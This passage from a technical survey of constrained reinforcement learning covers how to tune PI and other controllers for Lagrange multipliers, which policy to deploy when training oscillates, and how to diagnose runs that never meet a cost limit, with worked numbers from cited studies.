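| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.76 | None |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

PI control gave a steadier λ on all four tasks, but it clearly reduced violations only on Circle1 and Push1. Costs were still unstable near the limit with both methods. The percentages also leave out the time before a run first reaches the limit, which favours a rule that reacts slowly.

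These gains were far smaller than those in *Responsive Safety*, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because that study multiplied costs by 0.1. If the scaling applied both to the controller's input and to the cost in the policy update, a K_P of 0.25 would correspond to 0.0025 in unscaled units, which is still 25 times the value that Spoor and colleagues used.

The ratio K_P/K_I doesn't depend on the scaling. In *Responsive Safety*, a K_I of 0.001 gives ratios of 250 and 1,000. Spoor and colleagues used a ratio of 1, so under a constant excess, each update adds as much to the integral term as the entire proportional term contributes. By the formula K_P = K_I T/π, a ratio of 1 gives critical damping only for a cycle of about three updates, and their controller was in effect slow gradient ascent.

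Slowness would also explain why PI control did well on Circle1 and Push1 but badly on Goal1 and Button1, where λ probably had to rise further. When Spoor and colleagues searched for the best constant λ, they tried values up to 7.5 on Goal1 and 8 on Button1, but only up to 2 on Circle1 and 3 on Push1. With a constant excess of 23, a K_I of 0.0001 adds 0.0023 to λ per update, so λ would need about 1,700 updates to reach 4. At 20,000 steps per update, that is 35 million steps.

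Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one setting. Their results support their conclusion that PI control needs tuning for each task, but provide little evidence about how well a larger proportional term would damp the oscillation.

### Removing the scale of the reward

The right gains also depend on the units of reward, because the correct multiplier scales with them and λ takes longer to reach a larger value. *Responsive Safety* removes this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

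(1 − u) g_r − u β g_c, where β = |g_r|/|g_c|

At an optimum with a binding constraint, the two terms must cancel, which happens at λ = 1 for any task or limit. The value β is also the geometric mean of the endpoints of the range of useful multipliers. A small step at λ = 1 therefore raises reward and lowers cost whenever the gradients aren't parallel.

The experiments used PointGoal1 with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. The three versions trained very differently without the rescaling, but their costs, returns and multipliers followed nearly the same curves with it. Results in other environments were similar. A variant of the rescaling that compared the two objectives' effects on the policy's action probabilities also worked, but less uniformly.

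Spoor and colleagues trained without any such correction and list this as one of their study's main limitations. It is unclear how much less the best multiplier would vary between their tasks after rescaling.

The method makes the controller's gains easier to transfer between tasks. It adds one setting, the smoothing of β, but no damping. Because the correct multiplier is the same for every limit, λ no longer measures how much reward a looser limit would bring, so a designer has to multiply it by β to recover that rate. If few episodes incur any cost, noise can make g_c look much longer than it is, so β is too small and λ has to settle above 1 to compensate.

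### Quadratic penalties

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. For a single constraint, the policy maximises

J_R − [max(0, λ + ρ (J_C − d))² − λ²] / (2ρ)

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating this gives a policy update along g_r − w g_c, with the weight

w = max(0, λ + ρ (J_C − d))

The classical method sets λ to w only after the policy is close to optimal for the current penalty. The weight w itself changes as soon as the cost does. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.1, a cost of 48 and a limit of 25, w is 3.3, whereas one step of gradient ascent with η = 0.01 would raise λ only to 1.23.

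In the oscillator, ρ damps the swings exactly as K_P does. When K_P = ρ and cost is measured in the same way, the penalty and PI control produce identical continuous-time policy updates. *Responsive Safety* argues that PI control is preferable because the penalty also introduces a term with the curvature of the cost, which could weaken the damping. But PI control introduces the same term through λ, which includes K_P times the excess.

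The practical difference is that PI controllers usually estimate cost from measured episodes, while off-policy augmented methods often use a cost critic, which can respond at every policy step but may underestimate the cost. If ρ is too small, the swings persist, as they did when Wu and colleagues removed the augmented term from CAL. A very large ρ makes the policy update jump whenever the estimated cost crosses the limit.

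### One multiplier per state

A single λ sets one exchange rate between reward and cost for the whole environment. A designer who wants every state to be safe needs a separate constraint for each state s, with its own multiplier λ(s). A neural network can represent these multipliers, but the plain dual update then oscillates even more than with a single λ.

Because networks generalise, a gradient step that raises λ at one state also changes it at similar states, by an amount that depends on the network's weights instead of on those states' own violations. A violation inside a hazard can therefore raise the penalty at safe states nearby. The network may also lose the penalties it learned for dangerous states once the policy stops visiting them.

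SAC-ALaM, the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, first computes the value that the augmented method would assign at each sampled state:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ F(s))

Here F(s) is the predicted discounted cost from state s onwards. The algorithm then trains the multiplier network to match these targets, as in supervised learning, taking five small gradient steps every 200 policy steps. If violations remain too large for the current ρ, it raises ρ by 1 per cent, up to a maximum of 5. A fivefold increase takes at least 162 rises, or about 32,000 policy steps.

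The strict constraint, F(s) ≤ 0, allows no predicted cost. Since costs are never negative, the targets could then rise but never fall. Zhang and colleagues allow a default tolerance of 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies, and this also lets λ(s) fall. If touching a hazard costs 1, this tolerance corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of touching it immediately. The usual limit, an average of 25 steps in hazards per episode, is much looser, so SAC-ALaM isn't simply a better way of enforcing it.

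Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian oscillated strongly, as did a version with a multiplier network and plain gradient ascent. SAC with a PID update and SAC with an augmented Lagrangian were steadier but often had lower returns. SAC-ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. When they replaced its supervised step with gradient ascent but kept the penalty, oscillation increased again, so the supervised step also contributed to stability.

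The learned multipliers also made physical sense. When the robot moved faster, they were lower inside an obstacle, because the robot would leave it sooner, and higher around it, because the robot needed more room to brake. However, the convergence proof assumes that reward is concave in the policy, that F is convex in the policy, and that the networks represent both the policy and the multipliers exactly. These assumptions don't hold for the networks in the experiments.

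### Multipliers without a memory

Integral control lags because it accumulates past excess cost. A different approach computes λ afresh from the latest episodes. For a frozen policy, minimising the Lagrangian over λ sets it to zero if the cost is under the limit and to the largest allowed value if the cost is over. Adding λ²/(2β) to the objective instead makes λ proportional to the excess, λ = β(J_C − d), for costs above the limit. This is proportional control without an integral term, so the cost stays permanently above the limit.

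Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Their method, SDLA, chooses the λ between 0 and a maximum that minimises

τ log mean[exp((R_i − λC_i)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where R_i and C_i are the reward and cost of episode i, c is their average cost, and τ controls how unevenly the formula weights the episodes. Between its two bounds, the solution satisfies

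λ = β (c + m − d)

Here m is a weighted average of the episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high R_i − λC_i. If all episodes have the same cost, m equals c and the penalty begins when the cost reaches half the limit. With d = 25 and β = 0.1, λ is then 0 at a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at 20 and 2.5 at 25. A search that repeatedly discards a third of the remaining interval finds λ to within about 0.02 in 15 rounds, so the method needs no step size for the multiplier.

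Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian over complete training runs on two speed-limited walking tasks, with a limit of 25. On Ant, 6.7 per cent of SDLA's updates were over the limit, compared with 38.7 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. On Walker2d, the shares were 13.0 and 41.7 per cent. Final returns on Ant were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206. SDLA had fewer violations even though its multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's. In the PI runs of Spoor and colleagues, a steadier λ did not reliably reduce violations. Given both results, a smooth λ curve is a poor target for tuning.

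The early start explains only part of the improvement. A variant with the same slope and a fixed starting point at half the limit still exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on Ant and 74.1 per cent on Swimmer, where SDLA exceeded it in 27.1 per cent.

On HASARD, a set of six tasks with camera images at three levels of difficulty, SDLA was the only method tested whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. Its margin over PID control was sometimes thin. At the easiest level of Volcanic Venture, PPO with a PID update earned a reward of 45.2 at a cost of 50.5, just over the limit of 50, while SDLA earned 44.5 at a cost of 29.5.

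The weakness of a rule without memory is that the cost it settles at depends on β. Suppose all episodes cost the same, with β = 0.1 and d = 25. If the task needs a multiplier of 5, the formula gives that value only at a cost of 37.5, which is 50% above the limit. If the task needs a multiplier of 1, the cost settles at 17.5 and part of the allowance goes unused. A very large β pushes the cost towards half the limit. Consistent with this, the final cost in the Ant experiments averaged 12.3 when the quadratic term was removed, which corresponds to an infinite β. Yu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the constrained optimum when β equals λ*/m, but choosing that β requires knowing the correct multiplier.

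A log barrier also acts before the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the multiplier with a penalty whose slope is

1/(τ (d − J_C)), up to a maximum of τ

With τ = 2, the weight on cost is 0.1 when the policy's cost is 5 under the limit and 0.5 when it is 1 under. The weight reaches 2 when the cost is 0.25 under the limit, and stays there if the cost rises further. A larger τ lets the policy come closer to the limit but makes the weight rise more abruptly. If the task needs a multiplier above τ, the barrier can't hold the policy at the limit.

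On four speed-limited tasks with six seeds, the method's average cost stayed under the limit every time, while a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, exceeded it on three. The method's average returns were 3 to 28 per cent higher. It also pays an exploration bonus near the limit, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the barrier. Yang and colleagues also state that Lagrangian methods' total violation exceeds their method's by an amount that grows without bound. That can't hold in general, because a Lagrangian run that settles within its limit stops adding to its total.

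### Adjusting the policy's learning rate

A large λ makes the combined gradient longer and the objective more sharply curved, so a learning rate that works at a small λ may be too high at a large one. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) shows this on a task where a car has to drive fast within a speed limit. With λ fixed at 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, but with λ fixed at 5, the lower rate worked better.

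They therefore keep the PID update for λ and make the policy's learning rate depend on it, in one of two ways:

0.001/(λ + 3) or 0.015/(λ + 6)²

The first formula gives 0.00025 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 5. Both formulas have the same purpose as dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so code that also does the division corrects twice. The overlap is smaller with Adam, because Adam cancels most of the effect of the division but not a change in the learning rate.

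With these same constants, the method beat every fixed learning rate on two tasks and was comparable with the best fixed rate on two others. Chen and colleagues also multiplied the rates on the car task by factors from 0.2 to 4. Average return across these settings was 514 with a fixed rate, 529 with the first formula and 531 with the second, and return varied less than half as much with either formula as with a fixed rate. However, the average cost with the first formula was 11.0, above the limit of 10. A better learning rate makes the policy respond more predictably to λ, but finding the right λ still depends on the dual update.

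### A tuning order

PI control is a sensible first choice for a limit on average episode cost. It settles at the limit without advance knowledge of the correct multiplier, and it reduces to gradient ascent when K_P is zero. A designer can tune it in this order:

1. Feed the controller the undiscounted cost of recent episodes, in the same units as d. Keep the averaging window short, since every extra update of delay weakens the damping. If the scale of the reward changes during training or between tasks, rescale the cost gradient by β first, because every later setting depends on it.
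2. Set K_P and K_D to zero and choose K_I so that λ can reach a plausible value in the first tenth of the run. The ratio |g_r|/|g_c| gives a rough guess at that value. If it is 4 and the cost starts 20 over the limit, reaching it within 100 updates takes a K_I of 0.002.
3. Run one seed for at least two full swings of the cost, measure the period T in updates and set K_P to K_I T/π. If swings remain, double K_P. If the cost stops swinging but creeps towards the limit, halve it.
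4. If λ jumps with every batch, collect more episodes per update before adding smoothing. Any smoothing adds delay, so repeat the third step afterwards.
5. Add a derivative term only if the first overshoot matters, for example because the robot trains on real hardware.
6. If the return becomes erratic when λ is high, lower the policy's learning rate as λ rises.
7. Repeat the final setting with several seeds and compare the cost in fresh episodes, the return and the time over the limit. If λ is still climbing slowly at the end while the cost falls, raise K_I. If λ sits at its cap, raise the cap. If λ keeps growing and the cost doesn't respond, stop tuning the gains and check the cost critic and whether any policy can meet the limit.

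## Which policy to keep when training does not settle

Even after careful tuning, a run can end with the cost still swinging around the limit. The designer then has to choose which policy to deploy, and each option comes with a different guarantee.

| Option | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The last policy | None under the plain dual update, but some regularised and optimistic methods converge to the optimum | The proofs cover small problems and simple policies |
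| The best feasible checkpoint | A cost within the limit, if fresh episodes confirm it | The reward may be far below the optimum |
| A mixture of checkpoints | Average reward and cost close to the optimum | Some episodes follow a policy that is far over the limit |
| A policy that takes λ as input | A long-run average cost within the limit | The agent has to measure its cost and update λ in deployment |

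### Choosing a checkpoint from noisy costs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy's parameters. A natural rule is to save a checkpoint every few updates and deploy the one with the highest return among those whose logged cost is under the limit. This rule favours checkpoints whose cost was underestimated, because the logged cost is only an estimate.

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints. Ten have a true cost of 20 and a return of 15, and the other ten have a true cost of 30 and a return of 18. The limit is 25, and each cost estimate has a standard error of 9, as with 20 episodes in the earlier example. Each infeasible checkpoint then has a 29 per cent chance of an estimated cost within the limit, and there is a 97 per cent chance that this happens to at least one of the ten. Even with exact returns, the rule therefore almost always picks a checkpoint whose true cost is a fifth over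 the limit.

The trade-off between reward and cost makes this bias worse. The highest-cost policies tend to have the highest returns, so selection favors them whenever their cost estimates happen to be low.

Choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another removes this bias. With 400 fresh episodes, the standard error falls to 2. If the designer accepts a policy only when its average cost is at most 21.7, a policy over the limit passes no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Testing one checkpoint after another until one passes brings the bias back. With five infeasible candidates, the chance that at least one passes can reach 23 per cent. The designer would have to lower the threshold to 20.3 to bring that chance back to about 5 per cent.

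The test should also run the policy exactly as the robot will. Some evaluation code replaces the policy's random action with its mean action. This can raise or lower the cost, because the best policy for a CMDP often has to be random.

A feasible checkpoint can still perform poorly. The walker that Moskovitz and colleagues trained often met its height limit by lying on the ground. In the one-parameter oscillator, the policy is optimal each time the cost crosses the limit, but with a network, the cost can cross the limit at many different policies. The designer should therefore also check the tangential reward gradient at the chosen checkpoint.

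### Why the guarantees cover mixtures

Most convergence proofs for primal-dual methods apply to an average over training. Moskovitz and colleagues explain the reasoning by treating training as a game between the policy and the multiplier λ. Each side follows an update rule that performs, on average, almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and in λ, the averages of both converge to a solution, even if the individual policies circle it forever.

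A mixture policy gives the agent the average reward and cost of the saved policies in deployment. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of the saved policies at random and follows it to the end. If half of the policies have a cost of 48 and the other half a cost of 2, the mixture has an average cost of 25.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that drawing a policy at random requires the designer to store every policy from training and satisfies the constraint only on average over the draw. A designer who draws once and keeps that policy permanently has an even chance of deploying a robot with a cost of 48.

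With only one constraint, the storage problem is easy to reduce because two policies are enough. Suppose one checkpoint has a cost of 48 and a return of 20, and another a cost of 10 and a return of 12. Using the first in 39 per cent of episodes and the second in the rest gives an average cost just under 25 and an average return of 15.1. The designer still has to confirm the mixture's cost in fresh episodes, since noisy estimates can bias the choice of checkpoints here too.

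Combining the policies into one network is harder. Moskovitz and colleagues tried averaging network parameters on a problem with two states, and the averaged network did not converge to the solution. Averaging the action probabilities in each state doesn't work in general either. If one policy turns left to avoid a hazard and another turns right, the averaged policy can mix left and right turns on the same approach.

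### The monitoring problem

A single policy from training can be wrong for reasons other than oscillation. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a small problem in which even the exact multiplier does not identify a good policy.

An agent moves among three states, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can either stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. The best policy chooses between its two actions with equal probability in every state. It spends a third of its time in each state, so its average reward is 1/3.

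These constraints require a minimum amount of time in a region instead of limiting a cost, so each multiplier adds reward for visiting its region. At every step, the agent earns 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2, minus the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3. The best behaviour depends on the multipliers as follows.

| Multipliers | Best behaviour | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 every second step | Only half the time is left for two regions that need two thirds |
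| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | The agent never monitors R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | The agent never monitors R1 |
| Both equal to 1 | Any policy | Nearly all policies break a requirement or give up reward |

On the other boundaries between these ranges, some behaviours tie, but the best policy is never among them. At λ = (1, 1), every state gives a reward of 1, so all policies, including the best one, get the same reward and the policy gradient is zero everywhere. If a designer fixed the multipliers at their correct values, training would leave the policy where it started, apart from random drift.

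This is consistent with the zero duality gap, which concerns only the optimal value. With multipliers (1, 1), the maximum of the Lagrangian is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the reward of the best policy. The maximum is 0.35 at (0.9, 0.9) and 1 at (2, 1). Minimising over the multipliers therefore finds (1, 1) and the correct reward, but not a policy that achieves it.

Such ties are common. An ordinary decision problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem often does not. When the constrained optimum has to randomise, at least two policies must therefore maximise the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that a fixed weighted reward can replace the constraints.

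### Giving the policy λ as an input

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proposes to keep the dual update running after training. The method has two phases:

1. In training, sample states and multipliers, give both to the policy as inputs, and train it to maximise the reward weighted by those multipliers. Any standard algorithm will do, and the dual update plays no part.
2. In deployment, start with λ at zero. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps, compare what it collected with the requirements, update λ, and repeat.

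In the monitoring problem, the agent then switches between behaviours that each fail alone. The multipliers track how much time the agent still needs to spend in each region. With a dual step size of 0.5, a period spent entirely in R1 lowers λ₁ by 1/3 and raises λ₂ by 1/6. Soon λ₁ is no longer the larger multiplier, and the agent leaves R1.

The paper proves that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, and that the expected long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the dual step size. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by a positive margin, that rewards are bounded, that the policy maximises the weighted reward at every λ, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages.

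An ordinary primal-dual method can produce the same averages if it keeps training in deployment, but it has to relearn whenever λ changes. In the paper's test on the monitoring problem, its policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ passed 1, while a policy that takes λ as input switched immediately. The primal-dual run used a much smaller dual step size, so this isn't a fair comparison of speed, but the method has to relearn at any step size.

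In a larger test, an agent moved on a plane and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so this test doesn't measure how much reward the method gives up.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows a robot a dangerous stretch if safer ones follow. This is unacceptable when a single collision does permanent damage. A short deployment may also end before the average settles. If λ starts at 0, the robot first drives as if hazards didn't matter. A designer could instead start from the average λ of a trial run, since the starting value doesn't affect the long-run average.

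*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026), which applies state augmentation to radio networks, notes that the original method doesn't prescribe how to sample multipliers in training. If λ leaves the training range in deployment, the neural network has to extrapolate. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) uses a fixed dual step size, so its theory guarantees that λ stays within a bounded distance of its optimum, but not that it converges to it. In the paper's experiments, λ still ended up close to the optimum.

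### Breaking ties with regularisation

A designer who wants to deploy one fixed policy can change the problem so that each λ has a single best policy. An entropy bonus does this by favouring the most random of several equally good policies. In the monitoring problem at λ = (1, 1), the most random policy has equal probabilities everywhere, which happens to be the constrained optimum. If the requirements were unequal, the multipliers would have to move slightly away from (1, 1).

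Lu and colleagues use a simpler test, a bandit with two actions and no changing state. In terms of cost, the first action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the second has neither, and the limit is 0.3. The best policy takes the first action 30 per cent of the time. At λ = 1 both actions are worth zero, so again every policy ties. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best probability p of taking the first action becomes

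p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

Each λ now determines one policy, and p = 0.3 corresponds to λ = 1 + 0.85τ. A smaller τ makes the policy more sensitive to λ. An error of 0.01 in λ can move p anywhere from 0.28 to 0.32 at τ = 0.1, and from 0.14 to 0.54 at τ = 0.01. A weak bonus therefore requires small dual steps, but a strong one can reduce reward in larger problems.

The regularised method by Ding and colleagues adds an entropy term and a quadratic term on λ. It uses the same constant step size for the policy and the multiplier, so λ doesn't have to change more slowly than the policy. The method takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation below ε, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many iterations.

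### Optimistic steps

Optimistic methods stabilise the last policy without changing the problem. They replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the latest change will continue. In the one-variable oscillator, where x is the excess cost and the correct multiplier is 1, the updates become

x ← x + η [2(1 − λ) − (1 − λ_previous)]

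λ ← λ + η [2x − x_previous]

λ has just changed by about ηx, so the extra term in the first line is about −η²x, which pulls the cost towards the limit. The extra term in the second line similarly pulls λ towards 1. With η = 0.1 and simultaneous updates, each cycle is 27 per cent smaller than the last, whereas the plain updates made each cycle 37 per cent larger.

Both the policy and multiplier updates have to be optimistic. If only the multiplier update is, the damping in this example is half as strong and almost exactly cancels the growth, so the policy and multiplier keep circling the solution at a nearly constant distance. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some problems, training does not converge if only one of the two players is optimistic, whichever one it is. They suggest this may be related to PID control's lack of a last-iterate guarantee. However, an optimistic multiplier is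 the same as PI control with K_P equal to K_I, and in the oscillator a larger K_P makes the swings shrink.

Ding and colleagues also prove that an optimistic method's distance from the set of solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor with each iteration. This is far faster than their regularised method, but the factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit the states in the same proportions and that the agent can start in any state.

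### Tests on small problems

Ding and colleagues compared the methods on a small, randomly generated CMDP, using a step size of 0.1 for every method. The unregularised primal-dual method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. PID control was stable but far from optimal. The optimistic method reached the maximum reward of 8.16, and the regularised method settled slightly lower. Both satisfied the constraint at the end. Because all the methods used the same step size, the comparison provides little evidence of how well a tuned PID controller would have done.

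The oscillation died out at regularisation weights of 0.1 and 0.05 but persisted at 0.01. Cutting the step size tenfold made the swings at 0.01 less frequent and gave the best reward of the three weights, but slowed convergence. In another test, Ding and colleagues tightened the constraint by 0.1 during training, and the final policies of both new methods then met the original constraint with a margin.

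Ding and colleagues also tested methods that take 20 policy steps before each dual update. These oscillated too. They attribute this to the policy steps solving the inner problem only approximately. So letting the policy learn faster than the multiplier was not enough to make the last policy reliable.

### Optimism in deep networks

ReLOAD, by Moskovitz and colleagues, applies optimistic steps to neural-network policies. The algorithm keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both it and the current network on the current batch, because subtracting a stored gradient would mix two batches of data. It also limits how far each update can change the policy.

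In a game called Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and a constraint limits its time on the left side. The agent trained with the plain Lagrangian method alternated between catching balls on the left, but staying there too long, and ignoring those balls. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then caught the ball without exceeding the limit. On the walking task, the ReLOAD agent learned to move forward on its knees, which kept its height under the limit.

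Moskovitz and colleagues then tested five control tasks with eight random seeds each. ReLOAD had the highest average score at the end of training on all five, ahead of PID control and an agent trained with a fixed λ. They set that λ to the average final multiplier of the plain Lagrangian runs, so its weaker results are consistent with the lesson of the monitoring problem. But the score is the reward minus a weighted penalty for violations, so a policy can score higher without being feasible. They also chose tasks on which standard agents oscillate, which favours a method designed to stop oscillation.

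The cost limit affects how much training oscillates on a task. Suppose every policy's cost lies between 0 and B. With a limit of 0, the cost can never be under the limit, so λ never falls and cost eventually dominates the updates. With a limit of B, λ never rises and reward dominates. λ can move both up and down only if the limit is between 0 and B, where the cost can be above or below it.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that an existing suite of constrained control tasks used extreme limits, chosen to avoid oscillation. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will settle at an intermediate limit. A limit of 25 on PointGoal1 is intermediate, because plain PPO has a cost of about 48 there.

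### Faster rates and fewer assumptions

Many earlier proofs for the last policy assume coverage, meaning every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. This assumption fails for a robot that never starts an episode inside a hazard. Lu and colleagues do not need coverage and also allow several constraints, but they still assume that some policy is strictly within every limit.

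Their method combines an entropy bonus with a quadratic term on λ. It takes one or more policy steps per dual update, then holds the final λ fixed and optimises the policy once more before deployment. This last stage works because the entropy bonus gives each λ a unique best policy. The table lists how many gradient evaluations the proofs require for an error of ε, ignoring logarithms and constants.

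| Method | Policy steps per dual update | Evaluations | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1 | 1/ε⁶ | 64-fold |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 1/ε⁵ | 32-fold |
| Lu and colleagues, good initial policy | 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 11-fold |
| Lu and colleagues, good initial policy | 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 5-fold |
| Lu and colleagues, inner problem solved accurately | Grows slowly as ε shrinks | 1/ε² | 4-fold |

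Optimising carefully at the starting λ gives a good initial policy. Later policies then stay close to the best one for the current λ, so one policy step per dual update is enough.

On the two-armed bandit, an unregularised primal-dual method oscillated over 1,000 iterations, while the new method's loss of reward and constraint violation both converged to zero. Lu and colleagues also tested two small gridworlds, with 21 and 25 states. Their method converged without oscillating and faster than the other methods, whose settings they had tuned by grid search. In both gridworlds the agent is equally likely to start in any state, so these tests satisfy the coverage assumption that the new theory no longer needs.

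### How far the proofs reach

The strongest results are for tabular policies, which store a separate set of action probabilities for every state. This is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Lu and colleagues extend their 1/ε^3.5 rate to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. The features must be able to predict the value of every action in every state with an error on the order of ε⁴, or about 0.0001 for a target of ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Lu and colleagues report that an earlier paper from the same group, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), required an error on the order of ε¹⁶.

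Many of these proofs also differ from practice in assuming that the algorithm can evaluate its policies accurately without having to search for informative states. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that have to explore while they learn, in large problems with a known structure. Its regularised method was stable on a synthetic linear problem, while the unregularised version oscillated more.

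A bound that assumes fixed features doesn't apply to a deep network, which learns its features during training. Lu and colleagues leave general networks and large control tasks to future work, and Moskovitz and colleagues do not prove that the deep version of ReLOAD converges. Entropy bonuses and optimistic steps are still worth trying when a PPO-Lagrangian or SAC-Lagrangian run oscillates, but the last policy needs testing in fresh episodes like any other checkpoint.

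## When training never reaches a policy within the cost limit

Some runs never produce a feasible policy, so choosing a different checkpoint doesn't help. Their logs often look the same whatever the cause, with the cost levelling off above the limit while λ keeps rising. The table lists five causes and a test for each.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| No policy in the class meets the limit | Train on cost alone from several starting points. The cost levels off at a similar value above the limit every time. |
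| Feasible policies exist, but local search doesn't reach them | Some starting points, or a simple hand-written policy, get under the limit and others don't. |
| Violations are too rare for a usable cost gradient | Few episodes in a batch have any cost, and cost gradients from separate batches have a cosine near zero. |
| λ sits at its cap or rises too slowly | Training on cost alone succeeds, and holding λ at ten times its current value brings the cost down. |
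| The cost estimate is wrong | Fresh episodes show a cost over the limit while the figure in the dual update is under it. |

### Training on cost alone

A cost-only run drops the reward and trains the same network to minimise J_C. In theory, the corresponding policy is the one with the lowest possible expected cost, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines formally. The limit d can be met if and only if that policy's expected cost is at most d.

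If the run meets the limit in fresh episodes, a feasible policy exists and local search can find one when reward doesn't interfere. The problem is then probably λ, the cost estimate or the region the policy reached while training on reward. A noisy cost gradient could also be the cause, because noise does less harm when no reward gradient opposes the cost gradient.

A training run that never meets the cost limit doesn't prove that the limit is unattainable. The run may have stopped at a local minimum, or the cost signal may be too weak to learn from. Testing a hand-written policy is an easy further check. In PointGoal1, a robot that stands still outside every hazard has a cost of zero, so a limit of 25 is attainable. There is no such simple safe policy for a drone that has to stay in the air.

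The starting state or the form of the policy can put a limit out of reach. If the robot starts every episode deep inside a hazard and needs 30 steps to drive out, no policy has a cost below 30. Wagner and colleagues, who developed SB-TRPO, used policies that add the same amount of random noise to the action in every state. In a narrow gap, that noise alone can cause collisions. If the robot meets the limit with its mean actions but not with sampled ones, the designer can let the noise vary by state.

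### Rare violations and slow multipliers

Suppose the robot is trapped in a hazard for all 1,000 steps of one episode in a hundred, and the other episodes have no cost. The average cost is 10, which exceeds a limit of 5. But 82 per cent of 20-episode batches contain no episode where the robot is trapped. The cost gradient from such a batch is zero apart from critic errors, and a larger λ doesn't help because it multiplies zero. Larger batches help, and so does a training cost that rises gradually near hazards, as long as the designer still checks the original cost against the limit.

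A λ that rises too slowly can stay below the window, where each small step still raises the cost. This probably happened in Spoor and colleagues' PI run on Goal1, which never reached the limit. Raising λ's learning rate to fix this is risky. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to this rate and often trains unstably or balances safety and reward poorly.

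If a biased critic or a discounted total makes the cost estimate too low, λ stops rising too soon, which can hide the problem entirely.

### What λ does when the limit is out of reach

With a learning rate of 0.035 and a steady excess of 5, plain gradient ascent adds 0.175 to λ at every update. After 100 updates λ is 17.5, and dividing by 1 + λ leaves reward only about 5 per cent of the weight. Adam raises λ by only about 0.035 per update, so λ is about 3.5 after 100 updates, which leaves reward 22 per cent of the weight, and about 35 after 1,000, which leaves it 3 per cent.

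A run that keeps exceeding the cost limit therefore gradually becomes one that only minimises cost. If the cost still doesn't fall once reward has less than 5 per cent of the weight, raising λ further is pointless.

Training fails more severely when the code doesn't divide by 1 + λ. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a SAC agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then for 2.5 million steps under a feasible one. λ grew without bound, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. When they made the reward and constraint weights add up to 1, λ and the critic's loss stayed bounded.

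The accumulated λ also remains after the constraint violation ends. If a designer loosens the limit when λ is 17.5 and the cost settles 5 under the new limit, plain gradient ascent needs another 100 updates to bring λ back to zero.

### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

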